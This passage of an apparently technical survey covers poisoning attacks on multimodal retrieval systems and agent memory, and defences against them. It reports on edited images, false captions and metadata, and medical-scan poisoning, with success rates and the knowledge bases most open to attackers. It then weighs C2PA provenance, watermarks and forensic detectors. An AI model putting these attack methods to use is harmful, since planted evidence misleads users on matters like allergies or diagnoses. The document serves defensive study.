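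Tracking origins hardly helped because the altered pictures came in through ordinary uploads. Reconstruction alone still let through more than half of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Comparing plans stopped many of the remaining attacks, but it takes more computation with every retrieved memory because the assistant has to plan again for each one. Running the plans in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

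Qian reports that the detector wrongly flagged 3.2% of legitimate items. An adaptive attacker with full access to the models raised the attack's success rate from 8.3% back to 24.7%. An attacker who also tried to keep the two plans similar reached only 18.4%, since a memory that barely changes the plan promotes the product less effectively. The detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, dropped by 0.15 on healthcare conversations without recalibration.

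The shop may also be an easy case for this check. An assistant recommending a desk can draw on many memories of the user's taste, so it is odd if one photo changes the whole plan. But for the question about the nephew's allergy, one photo is supposed to decide the answer. Removing it changes the reply whether the photo is genuine or altered, so a check on influence would tend to flag a genuine photo of the peanuts too.

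## Edited, substituted and mislabelled images

An attacker who wants the assistant to call the noodles safe does not need a hidden pattern. They can erase the peanuts from the photo with ordinary editing software, and every model that processes the edited photo will correctly interpret it as a bowl of noodles with nothing on top. They can also plant a different picture, or keep the true one and change the text stored with it. The false answer can be in either the image or the text, so a defender who checks only one will miss some attacks.

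### One changed detail

Liang and colleagues designed their attack, Vis-Poison, to test how much a false picture can mislead a system by itself. The attacker adds one image per question, controls no text, and has no access to the system's models. Each image starts as a real picture that shows the correct answer. An automated pipeline of open models changes the detail that the answer depends on and discards edits that don't support the intended wrong answer. The pipeline is inexpensive to run because it needs only one consumer graphics card.

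Editing a real picture preserves its subject, and retrieval depends mostly on the subject. The captions of the true and edited pictures were within a cosine distance of 0.2 in 88.3% of 180 pairs, nearly as close as the pictures' embeddings. As with the rooster's toes, the edited detail matters only when a question directs the generator's attention to it.

The main test has 1,260 cases, 140 for each of nine kinds of edit. Without a picture, two screening models both answered half of the questions correctly and both got the other half wrong. Liang and colleagues added the false pictures to collections of 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 everyday photos from COCO and Flickr30k, two public image sets. The system fetched only the top-ranked picture and passed it, without a caption, to one of six generators.

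The attacker's false picture ranked first less often as the collection grew, falling from 89.1% of questions among 1,000 COCO photos to 72.0% among 30,000 when GPT-5.4 wrote the captions. A stronger captioning model did not protect against this. Among 30,000 photos, the rate was 57.2% with captions from Llama 4 Scout and 79.8% with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because a more specific caption matches the question better whether the picture is true or false.

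With 30,000 images, the full attack succeeded in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases, depending on the generator, the retrieval method and the collection. When Liang and colleagues gave the false pictures directly to the six generators, each repeated the attacker's answer in 68% to 73% of cases, so most of that variation comes from retrieval rather than the choice of generator.

The retrieval figures probably overstate how often false pictures would be retrieved from a knowledge base that already covers the topic. Liang and colleagues describe adding the false pictures to a collection of everyday photos, but they don't mention adding the true originals. A question about the gutters of one pub in Chester would therefore match almost nothing except the false picture. If the collection also held a true photo of the pub, the two would score about the same, and only one could be retrieved. An agent's memory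 is closer to the tested situation, since an altered lunch photo is often the only photo of that lunch.

The success rates are also higher because they count only edits that passed the pipeline's check. In a smaller test that kept all 180 attempted edits, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 60.0%, compared with 73.9% for those that passed. An attacker can run the same check before planting an image, so the higher figure better reflects what a system would face.

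### Which details are easiest to falsify

Success varied widely with the kind of detail that changed. These rates are averages over the six generators, for cases where the model received the false picture:

| Kind of edit | Example from the test set: true → false | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Downspouts on a pub: red → black | 86.9% |
| Replacement | What Rembrandt holds in a self-portrait: book → sword | 83.0% |
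| Sign | Name on a bar's sign: Tropical Isle → Bourbon Street | 78.6% |
| Surface | Mark on a mantis's back: spiral → star | 76.3% |
| Person | Medalists with facial hair: two → three | 74.0% |
| Shape | A bird's tail compared with its body: longer → shorter | 59.2% |
| Scene | Where the lights on an arch shine from: the base → the top | 58.7% |
| Count | Stars on a coin: odd number → even number | 58.0% |
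| Layout | Clock on a station front: top middle → far left | 53.9% |

Liang and colleagues suggest that layout, count, scene and shape edits mislead generators less often because they require more precise reasoning about space or number. If so, the lower rates reflect difficulty reading these details rather than caution, since a generator that can't count the stars on a coin will misread a true picture as well as a false one. The results don't show whether this explanation is right, because they don't report how often the generators read the true pictures correctly for each kind of edit.

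Erasing the peanuts would be a count edit, a category that includes changes to whether an object is present. Changing the allergen column on a photographed menu would be a sign edit, and sign edits succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than count edits. A photo of the menu, taken as a precaution, is therefore an easier target for an attacker than a photo of the bowl.

### When the model already knew the answer

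To measure how much parametric knowledge protects against false pictures, Liang and colleagues first asked each generator every question without a picture. They then took the questions it had answered correctly and counted how often the false picture changed its answer to the attacker's:

$$\text{override rate} = P\big(\text{attacker's answer with the false picture} \mid \text{correct answer with no picture}\big)$$

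| Generator | Correct with no picture | Correct with the true picture | Attacker's answer with the false picture | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.1% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 70.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.9% | 87.1% | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.3% | 75.6% | 68.7% | 59.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 54.0% | 82.9% | 68.1% | 62.4% |
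| Average | 49.3% | 83.6% | 69.8% | 62.4% |

A false picture overrode a correct answer in 62.4% of cases on average. The averages imply a rate of about 77% for questions the model couldn't answer alone, only about 15 points higher than for those it could.

The 62.4% override rate may partly reflect lucky guesses, which a picture could easily change. Some questions have only two plausible answers, such as odd or even, and a correct guess counts as knowledge. Guessing should matter less in the easier half of the test, where both screening models also had to answer correctly, but the override rate there was still 60.6%.

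The prompt matters too. It told the model to answer briefly and "based on the retrieved image", and didn't invite it to report a conflict. A model that answers "a sword" may be following those instructions even though it could have named the book. The override rate doesn't distinguish these cases from those where the image misled the model, and someone who reads only the answer sees the same result in both.

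Telling the model to ignore pictures isn't a workable fix, because it would lose the benefit of true ones. True pictures raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%, and from 20.6% to 73.7% on the harder questions, where people need retrieval most. False pictures also worked best on these harder questions, at 76.4%.

### False pictures with false captions

Many knowledge bases store each image with a caption, and the generator receives both. An attacker who can write both fields can make them agree. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, tested two versions of this attack on systems that search stored images by comparing them with the user's typed question.

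The localized version plants one picture and caption for one question. A language model invents a wrong answer and a caption to support it, and an image generator produces a matching picture. The tests used only questions that two models had failed to answer without retrieval, so the models answering them had little knowledge of their own to counter the planted evidence. Unlike Liang and colleagues, Ha and colleagues kept the true evidence in the collection. On 125 questions from the MultimodalQA question set, the system gave the attacker's answer in 22.4% to 46.4% of cases when the attacker had no access to it, and in up to 56.8% when the attacker could tune the picture to the retrieval model.

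Ha and colleagues also varied the picture while keeping the false caption, which gives some idea of how the image and the text share the work. These results are for MultimodalQA, with one retrieved item:

| Planted with the false caption | Retrieved | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true picture | 43.2% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| A blank picture | 0.0% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| A generated false picture | 36.0% | 22.4% | 41.6% |
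| A generated false picture, tuned to the retriever | 88.8% | 56.8% | 11.2% |

The system never retrieved the blank picture, so 4.8% is roughly how often the attacker's answer appears by chance. The true picture with a false caption produced that answer no more often, although the system retrieved it for 43.2% of the questions. In this test, a false caption had no visible effect when the true picture contradicted it.

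Ha and colleagues conclude that the attack works because it changes the image and the caption together. Their table doesn't include a false picture with an honest caption or no caption, so it can't show whether the false caption was necessary. Vis-Poison suggests it wasn't, because its pictures changed answers without any text.

On WebQA, a second question set, the generator received two items at a time and the localized attack was weaker. Even when the system retrieved the planted pair for 99.8% of questions, the generator gave the attacker's answer to only 23.0%. Ha and colleagues attribute this to the generator often receiving a true item along with the false one.

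The globalized version targets every question at once, much like the universal page that Shereen and colleagues tested. Its image is computed noise that shows nothing recognisable. Its caption asserts that the pair is always relevant, to get it past the reranker, a model that rechecks the top candidates and keeps the best. The pair does its damage by pushing out the true evidence, without making a false claim about any subject. With five such pairs and an attacker who had access only to the retrieval model, correct answers on MultimodalQA fell from 59.2% to 8.8%.

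The paper's main claim, that a single planted pair can reduce accuracy to 0%, comes from a test on WebQA in which the attacker had full access to the retriever, reranker and generator. On MultimodalQA, the same attack left accuracy between 1.6% and 23.2%. The attack was weaker when the reranker and generator were different models, lowering accuracy on MultimodalQA by less than five points.

### True pictures with false text

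*POISONED-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that include a picture, such as a photo of the White House with the words "Which building is this?" The system looks for stored pairs whose image and text together resemble the question. In the simplest attack, the attacker stores the user's own photo with text identifying the building as Buckingham Palace. Liu and colleagues call this a dirty-label attack because the image and its label don't match. The photo is genuine and serves only to get the pair retrieved, while the text supplies the false answer.

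For each of 50 questions, the attacker planted five pairs in InfoSeek, a collection of 481,782 pairs. Eight generators gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average, and 94% of the time on a second collection, OVEN. These rates are much higher than those of Vis-Poison, but the attacker also had more opportunity, since the system fetched three pairs and the five planted ones could fill every place. When a filter for exact duplicates left only one planted pair per question, success with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 98% to 54% on InfoSeek and from 96% to 78% on OVEN.

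Someone who moderates the collection might notice a photo of the White House labelled as Buckingham Palace. In the clean-label version, a generated picture matches the false text, so a reviewer who compares the two sees no contradiction. Such a picture usually doesn't resemble the user's photo, so the attacker adds a computed perturbation to bring its embedding closer. Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of text with all three pictures on InfoSeek, which isolates the image's contribution:

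| Picture planted with the false text | Planted pairs retrieved | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generated to match the text | 31% | 28% |
| The same, with a perturbation | 97% | 94% |
| A copy of the user's photo | 100% | 98% |

The clean-label attack used a perturbation budget of 32/255, twice LUCID's. At 8/255, its success rate fell from 94% to 74%. Liu and colleagues consider the attack hard for reviewers to detect even at 32/255, but Qian's raters already found images at 16/255 easier to notice than those at 8/255.

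PoisonedEye, another attack from 2025, also plants image-text pairs. According to Ha and colleagues, it targets systems that compare a user's image with stored images. Liang and colleagues report that its text contains injected instructions to the model, and that a text filter blocked every sample they tried. As in the dirty-label attack, the answer changes mainly because of the text.

Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, went further and left the images alone. Their attack, MM-MEPA, changes only the metadata, such as captions, tags and the alternative text that websites provide for screen readers. They model a system that ranks each entry on both of its parts:

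$$\mathrm{score}(q, I, t) = \alpha \, \langle e_q, e_{\text{img}} \rangle + (1-\alpha) \, \langle e_q, e_{\text{meta}} \rangle$$

Here $e_q$, $e_{\text{img}}$ and $e_{\text{meta}}$ are the embeddings of the question, the image and the metadata. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which equals cosine similarity when all embeddings have length 1. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the image counts. The attacker can't change the image's contribution but can raise the metadata's. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the image scores 0.30. Replacing metadata that scores 0.60 with metadata that scores 0.80 lifts the entry from 0.45 to 0.55, which may be enough to move it to the top. The attacker also keeps the new text close enough to the image that a simple comparison of the two reveals nothing unusual.

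Edemacu and Shokri's highest reported attack success rate, 91%, came from using SigLIP as the retriever on MultimodalQA. Even without an attack, SigLIP found the right evidence for only 15.2% of questions there. Their measure also counts any answer that appears in the planted text, whether or not the system retrieved that text. With CLIP as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the generator, the success rate was 50.0%, although the system retrieved the planted entry for only 40.4% of questions.

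The drop in accuracy is a better guide. With CLIP and LLaVA, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 41.3% on MultimodalQA and from 38.3% to 7.9% on WebQA. This conflicts with Ha and colleagues' finding that a false caption on a true picture did not reduce accuracy. Both experiments used MultimodalQA, a CLIP retriever and a LLaVA generator, and both systems retrieved the planted entry for a little over 40% of questions. The wording may explain the difference. Ha and colleagues' captions described a different picture from the one shown, while Edemacu and Shokri selected text for its closeness to the question and included the false answer in it. Neither study compares the two kinds of text directly.

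### What the attacker must be able to write to

All of these studies put the planted items directly into a test collection, so their success rates apply to an attacker who has already added items to the collection. How hard it is to add them depends on which fields the attack needs.

| Attack | What the attacker adds or changes | What the attacker must know | Where the false answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
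| Vis-Poison (Liang and colleagues) | One image per question | The question | The image |
| Localized MM-PoisonRAG (Ha and colleagues) | One image and caption per question | The question | Image and caption together |
| Globalized MM-PoisonRAG (Ha and colleagues) | One or five pairs for all questions | Typical questions, and the internals of one or more models | Neither; the pair displaces true evidence |
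| Poisoned-MRAG, dirty-label (Liu and colleagues) | Five pairs per question | The question and the user's picture | The text |
| MM-MEPA (Edemacu and Shokri) | The text of one entry per question | The question | The text |

An attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of a question. When Edemacu and Shokri rephrased the questions, CLIP retrieved the planted text about as often as before. For public subjects, such as a product or a landmark, an attacker can easily guess what people will ask. Guessing the user's picture is harder because it may be one that only she has, such as a photo of her lunch, though a shopper may well send a manufacturer's photo that is already online.

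Shopping sites are among the most exposed sources because sellers are allowed to supply both the picture and the description for their own listings. The false content can also serve a commercial purpose, such as steering buyers to a brand. News archives and scientific image databases may control their pictures closely but accept captions from staff or volunteers. Edemacu and Shokri name such collections as natural targets for a metadata attack. Vis-Poison would be harder to use there because it requires adding a picture.

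Liu and colleagues say that Wikipedia and Reddit are common sources for knowledge bases, and they expect strictly moderated sites like Wikipedia to catch a picture whose description plainly doesn't fit it. An edited photo with an accurate general description is harder for moderators to catch. The caption "The Bull & Stirrup pub in Chester" is still correct after someone changes the colour of the downspouts in the photo, so a reviewer would have to know the building to object.

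A company's internal collection is closed to outsiders, so an attacker probably needs an employee's account or a document the company imports. An agent's memory has no such restriction, since it stores whatever the user sends.

### A medical knowledge base

Medical systems retrieve stored X-rays, CT and MRI scans, with their written reports, to help a model draft a new report or answer a clinical question. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents M3Att, an attack on such systems. The attacker can't plant a copy of the user's scan, because it shows a patient the attacker has never seen. Genuine evidence would normally outweigh a few false entries, and a large number of false entries would attract attention.

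M3Att uses a picture to get misinformation retrieved and the accompanying text to deliver it. Small pixel changes move the picture's embedding close to regions where many medical images lie, so the system retrieves it for a wide range of scans. The attacker doesn't know the queries and needs only a rough idea of what the collection contains. The text misstates a condition's severity, diagnosis or risks. A report that calls a severe finding mild still reads like a normal report, and the scan next to it makes it look better supported.

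*Query-Agnostic Poisoning of Medical Multimodal RAG*, an entry in the security vendor Promptfoo's catalogue of attacks, summarises a paper on tests of five generators with five sets of chest X-rays and tissue images. The paper reports that the systems were less accurate with poisoned collections than with clean ones. On one set of chest X-rays, the attack's retrieval success rate within the top five results was 75.87%. In a separate case study, the share of poisoned items in the top five rose from 0.01% to only 5%. These figures are too far apart for either to indicate how exposed a working hospital system is, and Promptfoo notes that nobody has independently verified the results.

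The attack also requires write access to the knowledge base. Promptfoo describes vulnerable systems as having "writable or weakly governed" knowledge bases, which would include one at a hospital that imports outside cases without review. Promptfoo recommends that someone authorise and review each image-text pair before it enters the collection, and that a clinician confirm the retrieved evidence before it influences an important diagnosis.

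Promptfoo also advises watching for newly added items that turn up across unrelated queries. This could help detect M3Att's pictures, which are useful to the attacker only if they are retrieved for many different patients. It would do little against an edited photo aimed at a single question, because that photo, like a genuine one, appears only when someone asks about its subject.

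## Checking where an image came from and whether it was edited

The cheapest check on a stored picture is a cryptographic hash. When the system stores a photo, it runs the file through a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing one pixel produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that gives the same one. The system keeps the string where an intruder can't rewrite it. At retrieval, it computes the hash $h$ again and tests whether

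$$h(\text{file at retrieval}) = h(\text{file at storage})$$

An ordinary processor can hash hundreds of megabytes per second, so a 3 MB photo takes roughly a hundredth of a second. A mismatched hash always means the file has changed, though the change may be harmless.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the system stored. If the phone's clean-up tool erased the peanuts from the noodle photo before upload, the system hashes the edited photo, and every later check confirms only that this version hasn't changed. Most of the attacks described so far plant pictures that are false when they arrive, so those pictures would pass the check. An attacker who rewrites only the captions, as Edemacu and Shokri did, also leaves the picture's hash unchanged. A hash that also covers the caption would reveal the rewrite, but only if the attacker made it after storage.

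To learn anything about what happened before upload, the system needs a record that starts earlier, ideally in the camera.

### How Content Credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open specification for such records, which it calls Content Credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the effort draws on two earlier projects, one led by Adobe and the other by the BBC and Microsoft. Leica shipped the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, Adobe builds them into its editing software, and some image generators attach them to their output.

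The following steps come from version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January; version 2.4 followed in April. Suppose the user photographs her noodles with a phone that supports the specification.

1. The phone's software writes a set of statements about the photo, called assertions. They can include details of the camera, a thumbnail and the actions performed so far.
2. The software hashes the image file and records the result as another assertion. This is the hard binding, which ties the record to one exact file.
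3. It lists the assertions, each with its own hash, in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's holder.
5. If it can reach a time-stamping authority, it obtains independent proof that the signature existed at that moment.
6. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the photo's file.

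The protection comes from the way these parts depend on one another. Write $b$ for the bytes that the hard binding covers and $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ for the assertions, with the hard binding as $A_1$. In simplified form,

$$A_1 = h(b), \qquad c = \big(h(A_1), \ldots, h(A_n)\big), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(c)$$

where $c$ is the claim and $s$ the signature. Someone who changes a pixel changes $h(b)$, which then no longer matches $A_1$. If they rewrite $A_1$ to fit, its hash no longer matches the claim. If they rewrite the claim too, the signature fails, and they can't produce a new one without the private key.

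A program called a validator retraces these steps and grades the manifest. A Well-Formed manifest follows the format's rules. A Valid one also has an intact signature, made while the certificate was in force. A Trusted one also has a certificate that leads back to an authority on a trust list. The Trusted grade matters most because anyone can create a key and issue themselves a certificate in any name. C2PA maintains a list of authorities that issue certificates to cameras and software, and anyone running a validator can add others. A separate list covers time-stamping authorities (C2PA, 2025).

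The record can also survive editing. When a compatible program opens a signed photo, it can write a new manifest that lists the original as an "ingredient" and describes what the program changed. C2PA says version 2.3 lets users see more detail about some changes, such as resizing and added markup.

### What a trusted signature establishes

A Trusted result shows that the holder of a recognised key made certain statements about the file, and that nobody has since changed those statements or the bytes they cover. It therefore rules out both visible edits and hidden perturbations added after signing, since both change the pixels. The check requires no analysis of what the picture shows.

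But the statements can still be wrong. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, warn that validated provenance is no proof that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A signature also can't reveal events that nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. For the noodle photo, a true and a false picture can produce every one of the main results:

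| Validator's result | A true photo that gives it | A false photo that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, recorded as a camera photo | The phone signed it and nobody changed it | Someone erased the peanuts, displayed the result on a screen and photographed the screen with a signing camera |
| Trusted, with an edit recorded | The user brightened the picture | A clean-up tool erased the peanuts and recorded the edit |
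| Hash mismatch | An app compressed the picture but kept the manifest | Someone erased the peanuts but kept the manifest |
| No credential | An app compressed the picture and dropped the manifest | Someone erased the peanuts and deleted the manifest |

A system can do better in the second case if it checks what was edited. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where a picture was edited and, when possible, thumbnails of the earlier versions. If the edit was limited to the surface of the noodles, that is a good reason to doubt the photo when someone asks about peanuts. A memory system that stores only the word "Trusted" loses this information and would also treat an accurately labeled AI-generated picture the same as a photograph.

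The false photo in the first row is harder to deal with. Signing software on an untrusted device will sign whatever image data reaches it, including a fake stream injected through the hardware, a problem that *Signing Right Away* (2025) calls "garbage in, gospel out". Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance unless it has a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. Since version 2.3, C2PA's certification programme has assigned security levels to signing certificates, so validators can tell a well-protected device from a weak one.

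Finally, a camera's signature covers the picture but not the text that a knowledge base stores next to it. The White House photo labelled as Buckingham Palace in Liu and colleagues' example could carry a genuine credential.

### Validly signed false images

Nikon's first attempt to add signing to its Z6III camera shows how a false picture can get a valid signature. The company released the firmware on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault on 4 September, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a signed and an unsigned picture into one authenticated file. Nikon suspended the service, as reported in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), and said it would revoke every C2PA certificate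 it had issued.

Revocation is the right remedy because nobody can recall files that already carry a signature, but it works only if validators check for it. The available tools did not do so by default, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). When Horshack forced the check, his false images correctly failed validation.

The problem persisted months later. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) gave two validators an AI image that Horshack had signed with the camera. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, the other reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025 and the test to more than six months later, which is hard to reconcile with its publication on 23 April 2026. PetaPixel's account suggests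 that the revocation was already in force by 22 September, which would fit better.

The C2PA specification allows a validator to mark a manifest as Valid even if its certificate has been revoked. A manifest is Valid only if the validator has not rejected its certificate as revoked, and a validator that never queries the certificate's status meets that condition automatically. Golaszewski and colleagues explain that C2PA made the query optional to protect privacy, since it can reveal which image someone is checking. They argue that validators should instead download complete lists of revoked certificates, which the specification currently forbids.

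If a user had uploaded one of the false Nikon images to a memory system on 1 September, a check at upload would have passed it, and only a second check at retrieval could have caught it. When a company revokes all its certificates, genuine photos signed with them can also lose their valid status, particularly if they have no time-stamp.

Golaszewski and colleagues found three other weaknesses that matter for stored images:

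- Signers can exclude parts of a file from the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes the location, so the researchers were able to insert a false one, and a validator displayed it without detecting the change. An assistant that uses location to work out which noodles the user ate "near the office" could then pick the wrong meal.
- The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp. Someone can therefore remove it and attach another, which could make an old restaurant menu look recent.
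- Some credentials expire. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

The C2PA specification attributes a location to the signer only if it appears in one of the signer's own assertions, so location data in a photo's ordinary metadata isn't attributed to the signer even if the hash covers it. This is coherent, but a program that receives the location next to a valid signature is unlikely to apply the rule unless a developer has accounted for it.

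Under the specification, a manifest without a time-stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. A time-stamp prevents this by letting a validator establish that the certificate was in force at signing. An agent's memory is supposed to last for years, so the agent should validate each photo on arrival and store the result, the signer and the date. It should check again for revocation when it retrieves the photo.

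Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it for now in journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Many of the faults they describe are fixable. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. However, C2PA's critics and one of its founding companies agree that no revision of the format can make it show that a scene is true.

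### Losing a credential and recovering it

Few pictures in a typical memory are likely to come with a manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes credentials as opt-in and says that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip them. heise online's *Photo news* judged the damage from Nikon's fault to be probably minor, partly because the technology was "still hardly widespread". Neither source gives the percentage of images that carry credentials or how often platforms remove them, so a filter's design should not depend on knowing either rate.

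Retrieval systems also remove credentials. PixelRAG stores web pages as screenshots, which lose the manifests of all the pictures on the page. Shrinking photos before storing them breaks the hard binding, as does re-encoding them to remove hidden patterns. Mem0's store keeps only text. All these systems have to validate the original file when it arrives, because they can't do so from what they store. C2PA's format allows a system to sign its own smaller copy and name the original as an ingredient, but then everyone who relies on the copy must also trust the system's key.

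C2PA offers two methods, called soft bindings, for finding a lost manifest. A watermark is an invisible pattern in the pixels that can carry an identification number. A fingerprint is computed from the picture's content so that near copies give matching results. Either can lead a validator to a copy of the manifest in an online repository. The hash in the recovered manifest usually won't match the file, because the file has changed, and C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. The recovered manifest still shows that a signed version existed and who signed it, and it may include a thumbnail of that version.

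This tolerance of change is useful but risky. A watermark that survives compression may also survive the removal of a few peanuts, and the edited photo's fingerprint will still nearly match the original's. The edited photo could therefore lead to the original's manifest. If the system compares the two, it finds strong evidence of editing. If it only checks that a credential exists, it wrongly applies the original's credentials to the edited photo. An attacker may also create such a match on purpose. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites earlier security research on images built to inherit another picture's provenance this way.

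Young and colleagues prefer watermarks to fingerprints for automated checks. They see a manifest created in a secure environment and recovered through a watermark as a promising basis for high confidence. They think fingerprinting can't provide that confidence and becomes expensive at scale, though it remains useful to a person investigating a high-risk case by hand. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look authentic.

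Watermarks also have limits, particularly against diffusion models, which create or edit pictures by repeatedly removing noise. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends using diffusion-based editing as a stress test for any signal hidden in the pixels. Vis-Poison's false pictures come from a generative editor, so a watermark in the original photo might not have survived the edit, though Liang and colleagues didn't test this.

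### What a missing credential means

It may seem safer to reject every picture without a credential. Whether this makes sense depends on how many genuine pictures have one. Write $\pi$ for the share of false pictures among all uploads. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a picture without a credential is false:

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{none}) = \frac{\pi \, P(\text{none} \mid \text{false})}{\pi \, P(\text{none} \mid \text{false}) + (1-\pi)\, P(\text{none} \mid \text{genuine})}$$

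Suppose 1% of uploaded pictures are false and none of these has a credential, while 5% of the genuine ones arrive with a credential intact. These numbers are invented, since no measured ones are available. The absence of a credential would raise the chance that a picture is false from 1% to only 1.05%, and a system that rejected every picture without a credential would lose 95% of the genuine pictures.

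If the pictures instead come from a company's own cameras, and 99% of the genuine ones keep their credentials, the same calculation gives 50%. A missing credential is then a good reason to hold the picture back and ask where it came from, though it still doesn't prove the picture is false. The result changes only because more of the genuine pictures still have their credentials when they reach the system.

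New law will increase the number of marked pictures without changing this reasoning much. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026, though amendments may have changed the date for systems already on the market. The duty doesn't require ordinary cameras to sign their photos, and attackers can evade it. Vis-Poison's pipeline, for instance, runs open models on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker can leave out any mark or strip it afterwards. An unmarked picture may therefore be a genuine photograph, an older AI image or a deliberate fake.

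A mark that is present is more useful than a missing one. If a picture offered as a photo of someone's lunch carries a valid record of AI generation, the system has a specific reason to question it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* similarly notes that a disagreement between a watermark and a signed history gives a reviewer something concrete to investigate.

### Looking for traces of editing in the pixels

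A forensic detector looks for statistical traces that editing leaves in the picture itself, so it doesn't need a credential. A camera's sensor and processing leave a faint noise pattern, and a patch pasted in from another photo usually has a different one. A program that isolates the noise can reveal such a patch even when a person can't see it.

TruFor, published by Guillaro and colleagues in 2023, is a well-known detector of this kind. It combines the visible picture with a noise pattern extracted by a trained network, then looks for regions that don't match the rest. It produces a map of suspicious areas and a single score from 0 to 1 for the whole picture. The default threshold for calling the picture a forgery is 0.5.

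Liang and colleagues ran TruFor on 180 of their edited images, and it blocked seven, or 3.89%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 2% to 8%. The images' mean score was 0.1087, which wasn't close to the threshold.

Vis-Poison's editing method probably explains much of this. It uses a generative model that redraws the entire picture, including the parts that look unchanged. The erased or recoloured detail then has the same noise as its surroundings, so a detector that searches for a mismatch between regions doesn't find one. Liang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One test would be to paste the edited detail back into the original photo and see whether TruFor's score rises.

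Lowering the threshold might seem an easy fix. To catch even half of these images, it would probably have to fall to around 0.1 or below. Whether that is practical depends on how genuine photos score, and Liang and colleagues report no scores for the true originals and no false positive rate. This is a serious gap because a detection rate means little without a false positive rate. Consider a collection of 10,000 photos in which 100 are edited:

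| False positive rate (assumed) | Edited photos flagged | Genuine photos flagged | Share of flagged photos that are edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 28% |
| 1% | 4 | 99 | 4% |
| 3.89% | 4 | 385 | 1% |
| 5% | 4 | 495 | 0.8% |

At a false positive rate of 3.89%, a flag carries no information, because 1% of flagged photos would be edited, the same share as in the whole collection. At a higher false positive rate, a flag would make a photo slightly more likely to be genuine.

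Compression makes detection harder because each time an app recompresses a photo, it discards some of the fine detail that contains the noise pattern. *Signing Right Away* lists new image generators and compressed content as weaknesses of detectors. The paper argues for signing over detection, which is a reason to stress these weaknesses, but both apply to pictures in an agent's memory. The messaging apps that strip a photo's credential are likely to weaken its forensic traces in the same step.

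TruFor's result comes from one detector, one editing model and one default threshold, so it doesn't show how well forensic methods in general work in 2026. A more useful test would take pairs of unedited and edited images, compress both the way common apps do, and report the detection and false positive rates together. Liang and colleagues' 180 pairs would be a good starting point, because the two pictures in each pair differ only in the detail that the question depends on and in the traces left by the edit.

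Even a perfect detector of editing would not tell users whether they can trust an image. People often brighten, crop and tidy their photos, so flagging every edit would remove a lot of good evidence. A detector that also shows where the edit is would be more helpful, for the same reason that a credential with an edit region is. A detector would also miss a genuine photo stored with false text, because the photo itself is unedited. Perturbed images differ from these cases because their pattern covers the whole picture, and the TruFor test included none of them.

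### Delay, and provenance in retrieval systems

Signing takes more work than hashing. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, creating a manifest is "not a lightweight operation", because the software has to sign the claim and may have to fetch credentials from online services. The guidance recommends creating manifests as rarely as possible, partly because having fewer makes later validation easier. A validator has to hash the file and check the signature, both of which it does locally. It may also have to check online whether the certificate is still valid, or search a repository for a lost manifest, and these network requests probably cause most of the delay.

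However, neither C2PA's documents nor Golaszewski and colleagues' findings give a measured time for validating a signature, and Liang and colleagues give none for running TruFor. The closest figure is Qian's 0.08 seconds per question for tracking where images came from. That defence hardly helped and involved no published test of signatures. Qian's simulated shop also comes closest to a retrieval system that uses provenance to decide what to trust.

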